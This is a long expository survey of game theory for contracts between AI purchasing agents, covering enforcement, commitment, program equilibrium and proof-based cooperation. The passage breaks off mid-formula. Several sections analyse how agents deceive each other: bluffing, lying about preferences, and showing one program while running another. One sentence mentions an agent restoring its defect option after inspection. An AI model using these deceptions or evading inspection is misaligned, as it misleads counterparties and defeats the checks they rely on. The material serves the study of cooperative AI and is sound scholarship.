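# Contracts between AI agents: whether they need to know each other's intentions, and what deception does to cooperation

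## What a contract between AI agents is, and what counts as knowing an intention

An AI agent is a software system that acts on behalf of a person or a firm and can negotiate, place orders, make payments and hand work to other agents. Two agents that work for different owners often have something to gain from an agreement, but each may also have something to gain from breaking it. Whether such agreements can hold is a central question of cooperative AI, the study of how machines and people can improve their joint welfare. Much of the work uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. People who trade with each other face the same problem, and they rely partly on courts and penalties and partly on judging the other party's intentions. It is not obvious how much of either applies to software.

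### Two purchasing agents and a data set

Two purchasing agents, A and B, work for competing firms. Both firms want a data set that neither can afford alone, so the agents agree that each will buy one half and send the other a copy. A's own half is worth 1 to A after subtracting its price, and B's half would add 2. Sending a copy reduces A's payoff by 1, because its firm loses some of its edge once a rival holds the same data. The same values apply to B. If both send, each gets 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. If neither sends, each gets 1. If A takes B's half and withholds its own, A gets 3 and B gets 0.

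| | B sends (cooperates) | B withholds (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A withholds (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of an agreement that both parties want and neither has reason to keep. Withholding is A's dominant choice, meaning that it earns A more whatever B does. A gets 3 rather than 2 if B sends, and 1 rather than 0 if B withholds. If A thinks B will send with probability *p*, sending earns A 2*p* on average and withholding earns 3*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 2*p* + 1. Withholding is better by exactly 1 at every value of *p*, so if the game is played once, A gains nothing by finding out what B intends.

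B can do the same arithmetic, so both withhold. That pair of choices is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, where no agent gains by changing only its own. It is the only equilibrium in the table, and it gives each agent 1 when each could have had 2.

Suppose A writes to B beforehand and promises to send its half. A promise is a statement of what an agent will do that nothing outside the agent enforces. Making it doesn't change the payoffs in the table. An agent that meant to withhold its half would write the same message as one that meant to send it, so B learns nothing from the message. Messages that don't affect the payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked are called cheap talk. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe each player's incentive to defect as holding "irrespective of what the other player says or intends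 to do".

Talk can be useful in other games, though. Suppose each half of the data is worthless to its recipient without regular updates from the sender, and the updates stop for any agent that has not sent its own half. An agent that takes without giving now earns 1 instead of 3. A does better by sending if B sends (2 against 1) and by withholding if B withholds (1 against 0), so A should send whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to send. This game is a version of the Stag Hunt, and it has two equilibria, one in which both withhold and one in which both send. A therefore needs to know what B intends, and B's word is decent evidence of it, because a B that planned to withhold would get 1 whatever A did and would have no reason to lie.

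Following earlier work on social dilemmas, Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, names two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is the extra payoff from exploiting a cooperator, here 3 − 2. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector when one could have defected too, here 1 − 0. The original data deal has both, while the version with updates has only fear. Learning that the other agent means to cooperate removes fear but not greed, which is why good information leads to cooperation in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

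### From promises to contracts

The Prisoner's Dilemma calls for a commitment device, which is anything that removes or penalises an agent's later option to act otherwise than it said it would. Dafoe and colleagues call a device soft if it changes the incentives, as a fine does, and hard if it takes the option away. They also distinguish unconditional commitments from conditional ones, which lead to different outcomes in the data deal. If A commits to sending whatever B does, B withholds and gets 3. If A commits to sending if and only if B sends, B gets 2 by sending and 1 by withholding, so it sends. A large enough penalty for withholding would also work.

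A contract is an agreement enforced by something other than the parties' goodwill, such as a court, code, a mediator or an automatic penalty. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes contracts between AI agents as an external representation of the agreement that every agent can observe and sign off on. Besides helping with enforcement, an external record can make the terms common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Dafoe and colleagues think this standard is probably too strict for people, who may need only two or three levels.

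A commitment helps only if it is credible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that the committed party will follow through. Clifton's test is whether they have reason to believe it. Clifton's test is better wherever lying is possible, because a gullible agent may believe a promise without good reason.

### Four things one agent can know about another

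"Knowing what the other agent is going to do" can mean several things, and much of the apparent disagreement about contracts between AI agents comes from treating these meanings as the same.

A might know B's preferences, meaning how B ranks the four cells of the table. This is enough to predict that B will withhold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not to predict what B will do in the Stag Hunt, where B's preferences are consistent with either equilibrium.

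A might know B's intention, which is the action, or the rule for choosing actions, that B has settled on before it acts. "Send" is an intention, and so is "send once A's half has arrived and passed a check". Two agents with identical preferences can have different intentions, and either can change its mind up to the moment of acting. Dafoe and colleagues observe that understanding the other agent's strategy well enough would be sufficient for cooperation, but that learning it from behaviour alone is generally implausible, because there are too many possible strategies to search, one cannot observe a strategy, and the other agent may have reason to misrepresent its own. This is why there is interest in preferences and beliefs, which at least help to explain what an agent does.

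When B is software, A might also know B's program, the code or trained network that turns what B observes into what B does. A program contains more information than a stated plan because it also determines what B would do in situations that have not come up. But A needs some assurance that the code it reads is the code B runs, and even that may not be enough. Clifton imagines two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons after reading each other's source code. Unless someone verifies that the program's output controls the robot's finger, the code can return "cooperate" while the robot presses "defect". A must also understand the program, and Clifton expects the credibility of an agent's commitments to depend on how interpretable the agent is to others.

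Finally, A might know B's action after B has taken it. When both agents move at once, this is too late for A to protect itself, but a court or an automatic penalty can still respond to the action. To do so, the enforcer must also be able to establish what B did. An action or fact that the enforcer can establish is called verifiable. If B sends a file with the right number of rows but scrambled contents, A may discover this within the hour and still be unable to prove that the file arrived that way.

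Transparency is the degree to which an agent can correctly observe another's preferences, intentions or program before acting. An agent can be transparent in one respect and opaque in another. For example, it might publish its program without disclosing its goals, or its goals might be obvious but its next move unpredictable.

### What counts as deception

Deception here means causing another agent to hold a false belief about one's intentions, preferences or program because doing so serves one's own goal. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception, belief and intention through behaviour, so the definitions can be applied to software without settling whether a machine has a mind. In the paper, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition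 was false. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to cause the target's decision, the target believes the proposition and it is false, and the signaller does not believe it.

The main example is a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It defends or retreats, and the target sees this move, but not the signaller's strength, before deciding whether to attack. The target scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller scores 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if its move suits its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then scores 2 by bluffing, because an honest retreat would draw an attack and score only 1.

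The test for intention is a counterfactual. If the target had been certain not to attack, the weak signaller would have retreated and earned 3, so its only reason to defend was the effect on the target. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) states the general principle that an agent intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over an alternative. Sparing a defender is the target's best response, since it earns 0.9 on average and attacking would earn 0.1. An agent can therefore know that others bluff, respond as well as possible, and still act on a falsehood one time in ten.

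The definition excludes honest error. A submarine that truthfully reports a minefield's position over a noisy channel does not deceive the submarine that mishears it, and a tennis umpire who sincerely makes a wrong call does not deceive the player. The same would apply to an AI agent that misreports its stock because its records are wrong. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour, which seriously limits anyone trying to prove deception in a particular case.

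In the data deal, if A withholds its data no matter what it expects B to do, then A has no belief about B's plan in this behavioural sense, and B cannot deceive A about it. An agent can be deceived about another's plan only if its conduct depends on what it expects the other to do. Conditional cooperators, the agents that would have made the agreement work, are therefore the most exposed to this kind of deception.

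Lies about plans, preferences and code do different kinds of damage. If A lies about its plan, it says it will send its half and then withholds it, which exposes the lie. If A lies about its preferences, it might claim that B's half is worth barely 1 to it when it is worth 2, and ask for a side payment to make the deal worthwhile. B pays and A sends its half on time, so B gets a worse deal, but nobody has broken a term and an enforcer has nothing to punish. Hammond and colleagues add that uncertainty about how much the other side values a deal can make the negotiation fail, because each party weighs better terms against the risk of refusal. If A lies about its code, it shows B a program that sends its half but runs one that doesn't, and any arrangement that relied on B reading the program fails.

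### Two rival answers

One school of thought holds that the parties to a contract do not need to know each other's intentions if the contract is properly enforced. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) give the most recent statement of this view in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*. They point out that people have always cooperated without knowing one another's intentions, thanks to legal contracts and the institutions behind them, but they doubt that legal contracts transfer directly to AI agents. The text of an agreement cannot make an agent comply, since the agent may make mistakes, follow instructions hidden in a web page, or serve someone else's interests. The law does not generally recognise the agent as a person liable for a breach, and even if it did, a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care.

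So they propose enforcement that prevents the breach. Before each operation, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the agreed constraints will still hold. A gatekeeper program checks the proof and blocks the operation if it fails. In their example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family with a budget of 2,000 euros, using only hotels rated 7 or above. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking is blocked. The gatekeeper does not need to detect the commission. A gatekeeper for the data deal could take in both halves and release them together, which would remove the two outcomes in the table where one agent exploits the other.

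The opposing answer is that enforcement is never complete, so intentions still matter wherever a contract can't be enforced. Ciliberto and colleagues themselves accept that enforcing a contract cannot repair wrong terms, and that some terms need a judgement no formula gives, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For those terms, the parties appoint an "expert", for instance a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. An agent that cared only about its own side could then look for hotels that the expert would approve but that don't suit the family. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves contingencies of this kind open. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may help with this problem because they can carry out commitments that depend on very complex conditions. But even a complex condition has to refer to something the enforcer can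 check. Checking looks feasible for payment and delivery, but a good deal harder for quality and good faith.

### Where AI agents differ from people

Most of this would also apply to two human purchasing managers, but software differs from people in ways that affect both answers, and not always in the same direction.

Developers routinely copy software, so an agent may bargain with a near-duplicate of itself. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes how such an agent might reason that the other will probably choose as it does, so it should cooperate. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's, and the dominance argument for defecting (that it gives an agent a better outcome whatever the other does) still applies.

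Other parties can sometimes inspect an AI agent. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that one software system can read another's source code, much as one company can read another's bylaws. This makes it possible to write programs that choose their move after reading the opponent's program. Human negotiators cannot offer that kind of access. But Clifton points out that AI systems lack the signals, such as visible anger, that evolution gave people for showing what they intend.

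An agent may also be able to alter itself or build a successor. It could strengthen a commitment by deleting its own option to defect, or make the commitment empty by restoring that option after the inspection.

An owner can delete an agent or start a thousand more. Hammond and colleagues expect that agents this easy to create and destroy will by default earn little trust. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* reaches the same conclusion about their promises, which are only cheap talk when the agent may have no stable reputation to lose. The firm behind a deleted agent still exists and may remain liable. Deletion also makes one kind of commitment easier. Hammond and colleagues observe that an AI system could credibly commit to erasing private information after a negotiation, which a person cannot reliably do.

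## Theory of enforced contracts: what the parties need to know

### How a penalty replaces knowledge

In the data deal, an agent gains 1 by withholding its half, whatever the other agent does. The contract's penalty for withholding therefore has to be more than 1. Suppose A and B agree that an agent that withholds will pay the other 1.5, and that a payment system always collects the money. If both withhold, the two payments cancel.

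| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **A withholds** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 2 by sending and 1.5 by withholding if B sends, and 1.5 by sending and 1 by withholding if B withholds. Sending is now A's dominant choice, so A no longer has to guess what B intends. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the same contract as its opening example, with every payoff lower by 3.

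A also has good reason to sign, even if it knows nothing about B's preferences or intention. Once it has signed, sending gets it 2 or 1.5, and without a contract it would get 1. This holds because B pays the penalty to A as compensation. If the money went to the court as a fine, A would still get 0 whenever it sent and B withheld. Before signing, A would then have to judge whether the fine was large enough to deter B, which means knowing roughly what B gains by withholding.

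Real enforcers miss some breaches. Let *q* be the probability that the enforcer can prove a breach, and *f* the payment that follows. If A withholds, it gains 1 and pays *qf* on average. Any compensation A receives from B is the same whether A sent or not, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A therefore does better by sending when *qf* > 1, however likely B is to send. With a payment of 1.5, *q* has to exceed two thirds, and with a payment of 3, only one third.

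False accusations weaken a penalty too. If the enforcer wrongly charges an honest sender with probability *r*, the condition becomes (*q* − *r*)*f* > 1. A payment of 1.5 is too small if the enforcer catches 90 per cent of breaches but also charges 30 per cent of honest senders, because (0.9 − 0.3) × 1.5 is only 0.9.

The enforcer has to establish whether A sent its half, but not why. Christoffersen and colleagues make this requirement exact. The situation after the agents have acted must show whether everyone complied and, if somebody didn't, who it was. They prove that if all agents can observe the whole situation, and contracts can include payments as large as the most an agent could earn in the game, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it contains no threat that an agent would not actually carry out. (They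 also trained learning agents with such contracts.)

A contract can sometimes deter a lie that nobody could prove. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) describes a shopkeeper who knows whether a product is defective and profits from the sale either way. A customer would struggle to show that the shopkeeper lied, but can show that the product is broken. If the shopkeeper has guaranteed a refund, he loses money by recommending a defective product, and nobody has to establish what he knew.

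### Enforcement by future dealings

If A and B expect to trade data repeatedly, each can punish a breach by refusing to send anything afterwards. Suppose that after each deal there is a probability *δ* of another one, and that each agent sends until the other withholds, then withholds forever. An agent that withholds today gets 3 instead of 2, a gain of 1, but gets 1 instead of 2 in every later deal, a loss of 1 each time. The expected number of later deals is *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which is at least 1 when *δ* is at least one half. If *δ* is lower, the expected loss is smaller than the gain, and the threat of retaliation doesn't deter withholding.

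Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) point out that shirking can be difficult to detect and that agents have an incentive to shirk if they can avoid punishment. If a breach is detected only with probability *q*, the expected loss from breaching falls in proportion, and the chance of dealing again, *δ*, must be at least 1/(1 + *q*). When half of all breaches go undetected, *δ* must be at least two-thirds.

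Unlike a court, retaliation requires no proof. If B sends a scrambled file, A can simply stop trading with it. But retaliation doesn't make intentions irrelevant the way the payment of 1.5 did, because the punishment is part of what each agent plans to do. If B is going to withhold in every deal whatever A does, A should withhold too. Willis and colleagues cite the folk theorem, a standard result that infinitely repeated dilemmas have infinitely many equilibria. Some are bad for everyone, and the agents may disagree about which of the others they prefer.

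Suppose A and B each choose between two rules, retaliating and always withholding, and *δ* is three quarters, so they can expect four deals in all. Two retaliators earn 8 each, and two constant withholders earn 4 each. If a retaliator meets a withholder, the retaliator earns 3 and the withholder 6. A should therefore be a retaliator only if it thinks the chance that B is one too is above one third. If *δ* is 0.6, this threshold rises to two thirds. Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like a Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the better choice only if the other party is likely enough to cooperate too.

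### Why both sides have to accept

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2002) examines whether binding offers that each agent makes separately can replace a jointly accepted contract. For example, A could offer to pay B for sending, and B could do the same for A. In the paper's model, the agents simultaneously announce payments that depend on what everyone then does. All the offers are public and a court enforces them, but no offer needs anyone else's consent.

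Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two people decide whether to contribute to a shared good. Contributing costs 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person, and the second is worth another 3 to each. If both contribute, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. If only one contributes, that person gets −1 and the other gets 4.

If each party offers the other 2 for contributing, then both contributing is an equilibrium. But one party, Row, can do better by instead offering the other slightly more than 1 for every contribution, including Row's own. Row would then hand back over half of the reward it gets for contributing, so it no longer has reason to contribute. The other party still does, because the payment just covers the loss from contributing alone. Row ends up with almost 3 and the other party with almost nothing, and the total drops from 4 to 3. Since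 the other party could gain by making the same change, the offers that would have supported cooperation don't last.

Jackson and Wilkie's general test compares what an agent gets from an outcome with what it could get if it were the only one able to make offers. In a two-player game, no outcome can last if it gives either agent less than that second amount. In the contribution game, that amount is 3 and cooperation gives an agent only 2, so cooperation fails the test. But they also give a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation passes.

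The data deal also passes, but with no margin. If only A could make offers, its best alternative to cooperating would be to withhold its own half and pay B just over 1 for sending. That would leave A with just under 2, which is less than the 2 it gets from cooperation. If taking without giving were worth 3.5 instead of 3, the same plan would earn A almost 2.5 and cooperation would collapse. For symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas in general, the conditions imply that one-sided offers can support cooperation if and only if greed is no larger than fear.

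The journal version, *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), keeps the main conclusion that binding offers don't always lead to efficient outcomes, even when everyone has complete information and contracting is free. In *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, Qin (2005) also found that the payoffs matter. He studied penalties that players set for their own defection and rewards for cooperation, and sorted Prisoner's Dilemmas into four classes by which of the two can bring about cooperation.

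An offer of payment can lower the total payoff even if no one ever pays it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows this with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The total payoff is highest, at 3, when the first driver swerves and gets 1 while the second goes straight and gets 2. The first driver offers to pay the second 20 if exactly this happens. Swerving is now so unattractive to the first driver that it will certainly go straight, so the second has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the second gets 0, and the total falls to 2.

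Requiring consent solves most of this problem. Geffner and colleagues show that efficient outcomes become possible again if any agent can cancel all the offers once they are public. They consider such a veto unrealistic, because it lets agents annul other agents' binding commitments. They propose instead that agents commit in small, capped steps and continue only while everyone agrees. No single step is large enough to destroy the equilibrium the agents would fall back on, so an agent that makes a hostile offer gets only the fallback payoff. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a simpler protection, a clause in the joint contract that excludes any further contracts between the parties.

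In Christoffersen and colleagues' model, one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can reject it. This secures an efficient outcome but not a fair one. In the data deal, A could propose the penalty of 1.5 and a signing fee of 0.99. B would get 1.01 under the contract and 1 without it, so B should accept, and A would get 2.99. A has to know B's preferences to set the fee this precisely, and B may lie about them even when enforcement is perfect. Christoffersen and colleagues find that the outcome can be inefficient again with two or more proposers, although letting both agents make proposals might look fairer.

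The order of commitments matters too. In Geffner's model of advice, the adviser and the recipient can each commit to payments that depend on facts the enforcer verifies later. When they commit simultaneously, the total payoff can be lower than in every equilibrium of the game without commitments. If the recipient commits first, there is always an equilibrium with the highest possible total, though there may also be bad ones.

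Adding parties can help or hurt. Jackson and Wilkie find cooperation easier to support with three or more agents, partly because an agent with no stake in the deal can hold the others' deposits. Paltseva and Ellingsen study negotiated agreements in *Confining the Coase Theorem*. They find that all the equilibria they consider are efficient with two parties, but that with more than two, none are efficient in some situations if parties can choose to stay out of the negotiation.

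### Where intentions come back

Under the contract for 1.5, a party that breached always lost more than it gained. If B would no longer lose more than it gains by breaching, A has to decide how much it trusts B before signing.

Suppose the contract reliably binds A, so that A will send, but B's side is harder to enforce. Let *m* be the compensation A recovers on average if B withholds, and *p* the probability that B sends. Signing is worth 2*p* + *m*(1 − *p*) to A, and refusing is worth 1. A should sign when *p* is greater than (1 − *m*)/(2 − *m*).

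| Average compensation if B withholds | Confidence A needs that B will send |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 50% |
| 0.25 | more than 43% |
| 0.5 | more than 33% |
| 0.75 | more than 20% |
| above 1 | none |

Enforcement and trust are therefore partial substitutes, and even a weak contract reduces the trust A needs. But if *m* is below 1, B gains by withholding, so B's payoffs in the table give A no reason to trust B. A needs some other reason, perhaps B's past conduct or what A knows about the firm behind B.

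One cause of a low *m* is an action that the enforcer can't verify. Suppose the contract requires an accurate data set, but when B scrambles a file, A can prove it only one time in three. A payment of 1.5 then yields 0.5 on average. Raising the payment above 3 would solve the problem in theory, if B could pay it and the enforcer made few false accusations.

A contract may also fail to cover some cases. If B's supplier issues corrections a week after the exchange and the contract never mentioned corrections, B can keep them without penalty, so *m* is 0 in that case, however strict the contract is about everything else. The gap can affect behaviour long before the case arises. A may hesitate to spend money adapting its systems to B's format, because B could later demand more before handing over the corrections. Economists call this the hold-up problem. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated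 Contracts* relates it to language-model agents, which are reluctant to rely on future cooperation when their benefits depend on what others do. One of its set-ups uses the whole negotiation conversation as the contract, to study how far ambiguous or missing terms cause enforcement to fail.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI, mainly to the relationship between designers and their systems. A designer can't specify the right behaviour for every situation, much as the parties to a contract can't foresee every case. They argue that human contracts work despite their gaps because law and shared norms supply terms that nobody wrote down, and they propose research on AI systems that could fill in missing terms as people do. For agents A and B trading with each other, this would mean that A needs to know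 how B interprets gaps in their contract, which is close to knowing B's intention.

Finally, B may have little or nothing to seize. *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026) describes this problem for debt. When a borrower reneges, a court liquidates its assets, and the investor recovers the same amount whatever interest rate the contract specified. Similarly, a penalty of 100 deters an agent that holds 2 no more than a penalty of 2 does. The paper gives a contract full credibility when the other party is certain to be of a type that honours it, and partial credibility when it might be of a type that reneges, so A still has to judge which type B is.

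An agent that can abandon its account and open another is even harder to hold to a contract, because the court finds the old account empty and any retaliation falls on a name that nobody uses any more. A deposit solves this if B pays it before the exchange and it is large enough for *qf* to exceed 1. The gatekeeper that Ciliberto and colleagues propose doesn't require a deposit, because it blocks the breach instead of penalizing it.

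### Mutual knowledge and the jointly signed contract

Some agreements can fail even when neither party is tempted to cheat. Suppose A and B can each join a shared project or work alone. If both join, each gets 4. An agent that works alone gets 3 whatever the other does, and an agent that joins by itself gets 0. This is another Stag Hunt, with the shared project as the stag and working alone as the hare. If A believes B will join with probability *p*, A gets 4*p* on average by joining, so it should join only if *p* is above 75 per cent.

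B does the same calculation, so A has to judge whether B is more than 75 per cent confident in A, which depends on what B thinks A expects, and so on. Both agents might work alone even though each prefers the project and knows that the other does too.

In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed, with his electronic mail game, why exchanging messages may never make them sure. In a version with the payoffs above, only A can see whether the project is available, and usually it isn't, in which case joining pays nothing. When it is available, A's system automatically sends B a message, B's system automatically acknowledges it, A's system acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

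If B receives nothing, the project is probably unavailable, so B works alone. Suppose A has sent the first message and heard nothing back. Either A's message got lost, which had a probability of 1 per cent, or it arrived and the acknowledgement got lost, which had a probability of 0.99 per cent. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case B works alone. A can therefore be at most 49.7 per cent confident that B will join, so A works alone too.

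Now suppose B has acknowledged A's message and heard nothing more. By the same arithmetic, the acknowledgement is slightly more likely to have been lost than A's reply. If the acknowledgement was lost, A is in the position just described and will work alone, so B should too. The same argument applies after each further message. Even after a hundred messages, when both agents know that the project is available and each knows that the other knows, through many levels, neither joins.

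*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes this as a sharp discontinuity. Cooperation is an equilibrium when the agents have common knowledge that the project is available, but not at any finite level of knowing that the other knows. According to *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015), Rubinstein's model predicts the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a game like this one, that is the choice that does better if the other agent is equally likely to cooperate or work alone. Here it is working alone, which yields 3, compared with an average of 2 for cooperating. Computer scientists know a closely related game as the coordinated attack problem, and *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) cites proofs of the same impossibility from research on distributed systems.

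People are less cautious than this. Rubinstein ran no experiments, but *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports one in which participants tried to coordinate when they had only shared knowledge, and seemed to treat a few levels of it as common knowledge. An agent that reasons like these participants will sometimes join alone and get 0, while one that reasons like a game theorist will miss projects that would have succeeded.

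The result also depends on the payoffs, because it holds only if an agent needs better than roughly even odds to take the risk. Suppose an existing contract states that when the project is available, an agent that stays out pays *f* to one that joins. The confidence needed to join falls to (3 − *f*)/4. With a payment of 2, this is 25 per cent, so A's confidence of 49.7 per cent after sending the first message is enough for it to join. With a payment above 3, joining is dominant and A needs no confidence.

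A contract can also remove the risk without any penalty, by stating that neither agent has joined until both signatures are on the same record. An agent that signs gets 4 if the other signs and can still work alone for 3 if the other doesn't, so signing is safe however little A knows about B. Exchanged messages can't achieve this, because whoever sent the last one doesn't know whether it arrived. According to the textbook *Game Theory* (2015), a successful coordination strategy has to rest on events that are common knowledge when they occur. Two signatures on a record that both agents are watching are such an event.

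If the agents have to check the record over an unreliable network, A may again not know whether B has seen the second signature. The enforcer can solve this by starting the project for both agents as soon as that signature arrives, whether or not the notice reaches them.

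## Theory of agents that can read each other's programs

Suppose A and B can't be punished by a court, by a gatekeeper or in a future deal, but each can read the other's code before acting. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems, which publish their code because donors ask for it. Each fund has 10,000 dollars to give away. Both value a dollar spent fighting global warming at 2, and each values a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3.

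If both funds give to global warming, each scores 40,000, and if both clean streets, each scores 30,000. If one cleans streets while the other gives to global warming, the first scores 50,000 and the second 20,000. Dividing each score by 10,000 and subtracting 2 gives the payoffs of the data deal.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program can read the other's text and then chooses an action for its player. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz proposes a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

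If the owners of A and B both submit this matching program, both agents send their data and get 2. If B's owner submits anything else, the texts differ, A withholds, and B gets at most 1. Neither owner can gain by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, an equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld credit McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998) with finding the same solution earlier.

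The matching program makes B's action depend on A's program, so A's owner has a reason to cooperate. The usual argument for withholding cooperation doesn't apply here because it assumes that B's action is fixed.

The matching program is also safe to submit. If B's program always withholds, A withholds too and gets 1, the same payoff it would have got anyway. A's owner could miss a deal but won't be the only one to send.

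Tennenholtz also proves a counterpart of the folk theorem for repeated games. In any game, program equilibria can produce exactly the payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of the players' actions, possibly randomised, yields them. They are individually rational if each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. In the proof, every player submits the same program text, which specifies each player's part in the target outcome and a punishment for anyone who submits a different one.

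Each agent in the data deal can guarantee itself 1, so the theorem covers the outcome where both send and get 2 each. It also covers the outcome where B always sends and A sends only 60 per cent of the time, which gives A 2.4 and B 1.2. Two programs that always withhold are also an equilibrium. The owners may therefore disagree about which equilibrium to aim for, even with perfect transparency.

Exact matching is too brittle for most practical uses. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that one extra space would break the match. The match would also fail if one owner wrote "if they are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other wrote the equivalent "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two charitable funds would probably have code specific to their own causes, so their programs would not match. Owners who can talk beforehand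 could agree on a text, but programs written independently would almost certainly defect against each other.

Looser checks of a program's text are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from about 2014 in which some programs looked for particular words in their opponents' code. He thinks the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

Testing what the other program does seems better than testing how its author wrote it. Researchers describe programs that test behaviour as more robust, but Oesterheld told Filan that the literature usually leaves robustness undefined. It is unclear, for example, how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95 per cent of the time.

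### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses mathematical logic to remove the need for identical code. It describes a program that cooperates with an opponent if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, even if their code is completely different.

Two such programs cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This is not obvious. Each sends only if it can prove that the other sends, so it looks as if neither could get started. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent guessed that the search for a proof would fail and the programs would defect.

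By Löb's theorem, if a system of logic can show that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then the system can prove the statement. Critch and colleagues mention Raymond Smullyan's story of a cure whose success depends on the patient believing in it. In the data deal, the statement is "both agents send". If there were a proof of it, both agents would find the proof and send, which would make the statement true. The proof therefore exists, so the agents find it and send.

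The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, both agents will send." Suppose S is provable. The agents can then verify that it is, and combining this fact with S gives them a proof that both will send. Having found that proof, they send. This shows that if S is provable, both agents send, which is what S states. S is therefore proved, so both agents send.

Barasz and colleagues assume that the programs have unlimited time to look for proofs. Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches that stop at a fixed length, and Critch and colleagues apply it to a program called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". If the limit is long enough, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other. DUPOC never cooperates with an opponent that defects, provided that its logic proves only true statements. But it may defect against an opponent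 that would cooperate, if the opponent's code is too complex to verify within the limit.

Programs can cooperate without proof that the other is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues also consider programs that look for a proof that the other will cooperate with at least a given probability and, if they find one, cooperate with that probability themselves. If the probability is 95 per cent, both cooperate at least 90 per cent of the time.

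Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could do something similar. Two organisations could inspect each other and, if each is disposed to cooperate once it knows the other will, sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would be circular, but it would be correct if the organisations did have those dispositions. Critch and colleagues stress that it would not be a contract, because it would add no means of enforcement. Each side would cooperate because of what it had learned about the other's policies.

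Searching for proofs can be very slow. The simplest method is to try every string of characters in alphabetical order, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever the order, so a program could try the known proof of cooperation first and finish almost at once. They conjecture that a working version could run on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

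### Cooperation by simulation

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability *e*, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

If A and B both use this program, A may simulate B, which may simulate A, and so on. At each level, the program has a probability *e* of cooperating without simulating anything, so the chain eventually ends. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the real A. If *e* is 1 per cent, the chain contains 99 simulations on average.

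Suppose A uses this program and B sends with probability *q*. A then sends with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*. B starts from 1, loses 1 whenever it sends and gains 2 whenever A sends, so its average payoff is

1 − *q* + 2(*e* + (1 − *e*)*q*) = 1 + 2*e* + *q*(1 − 2*e*).

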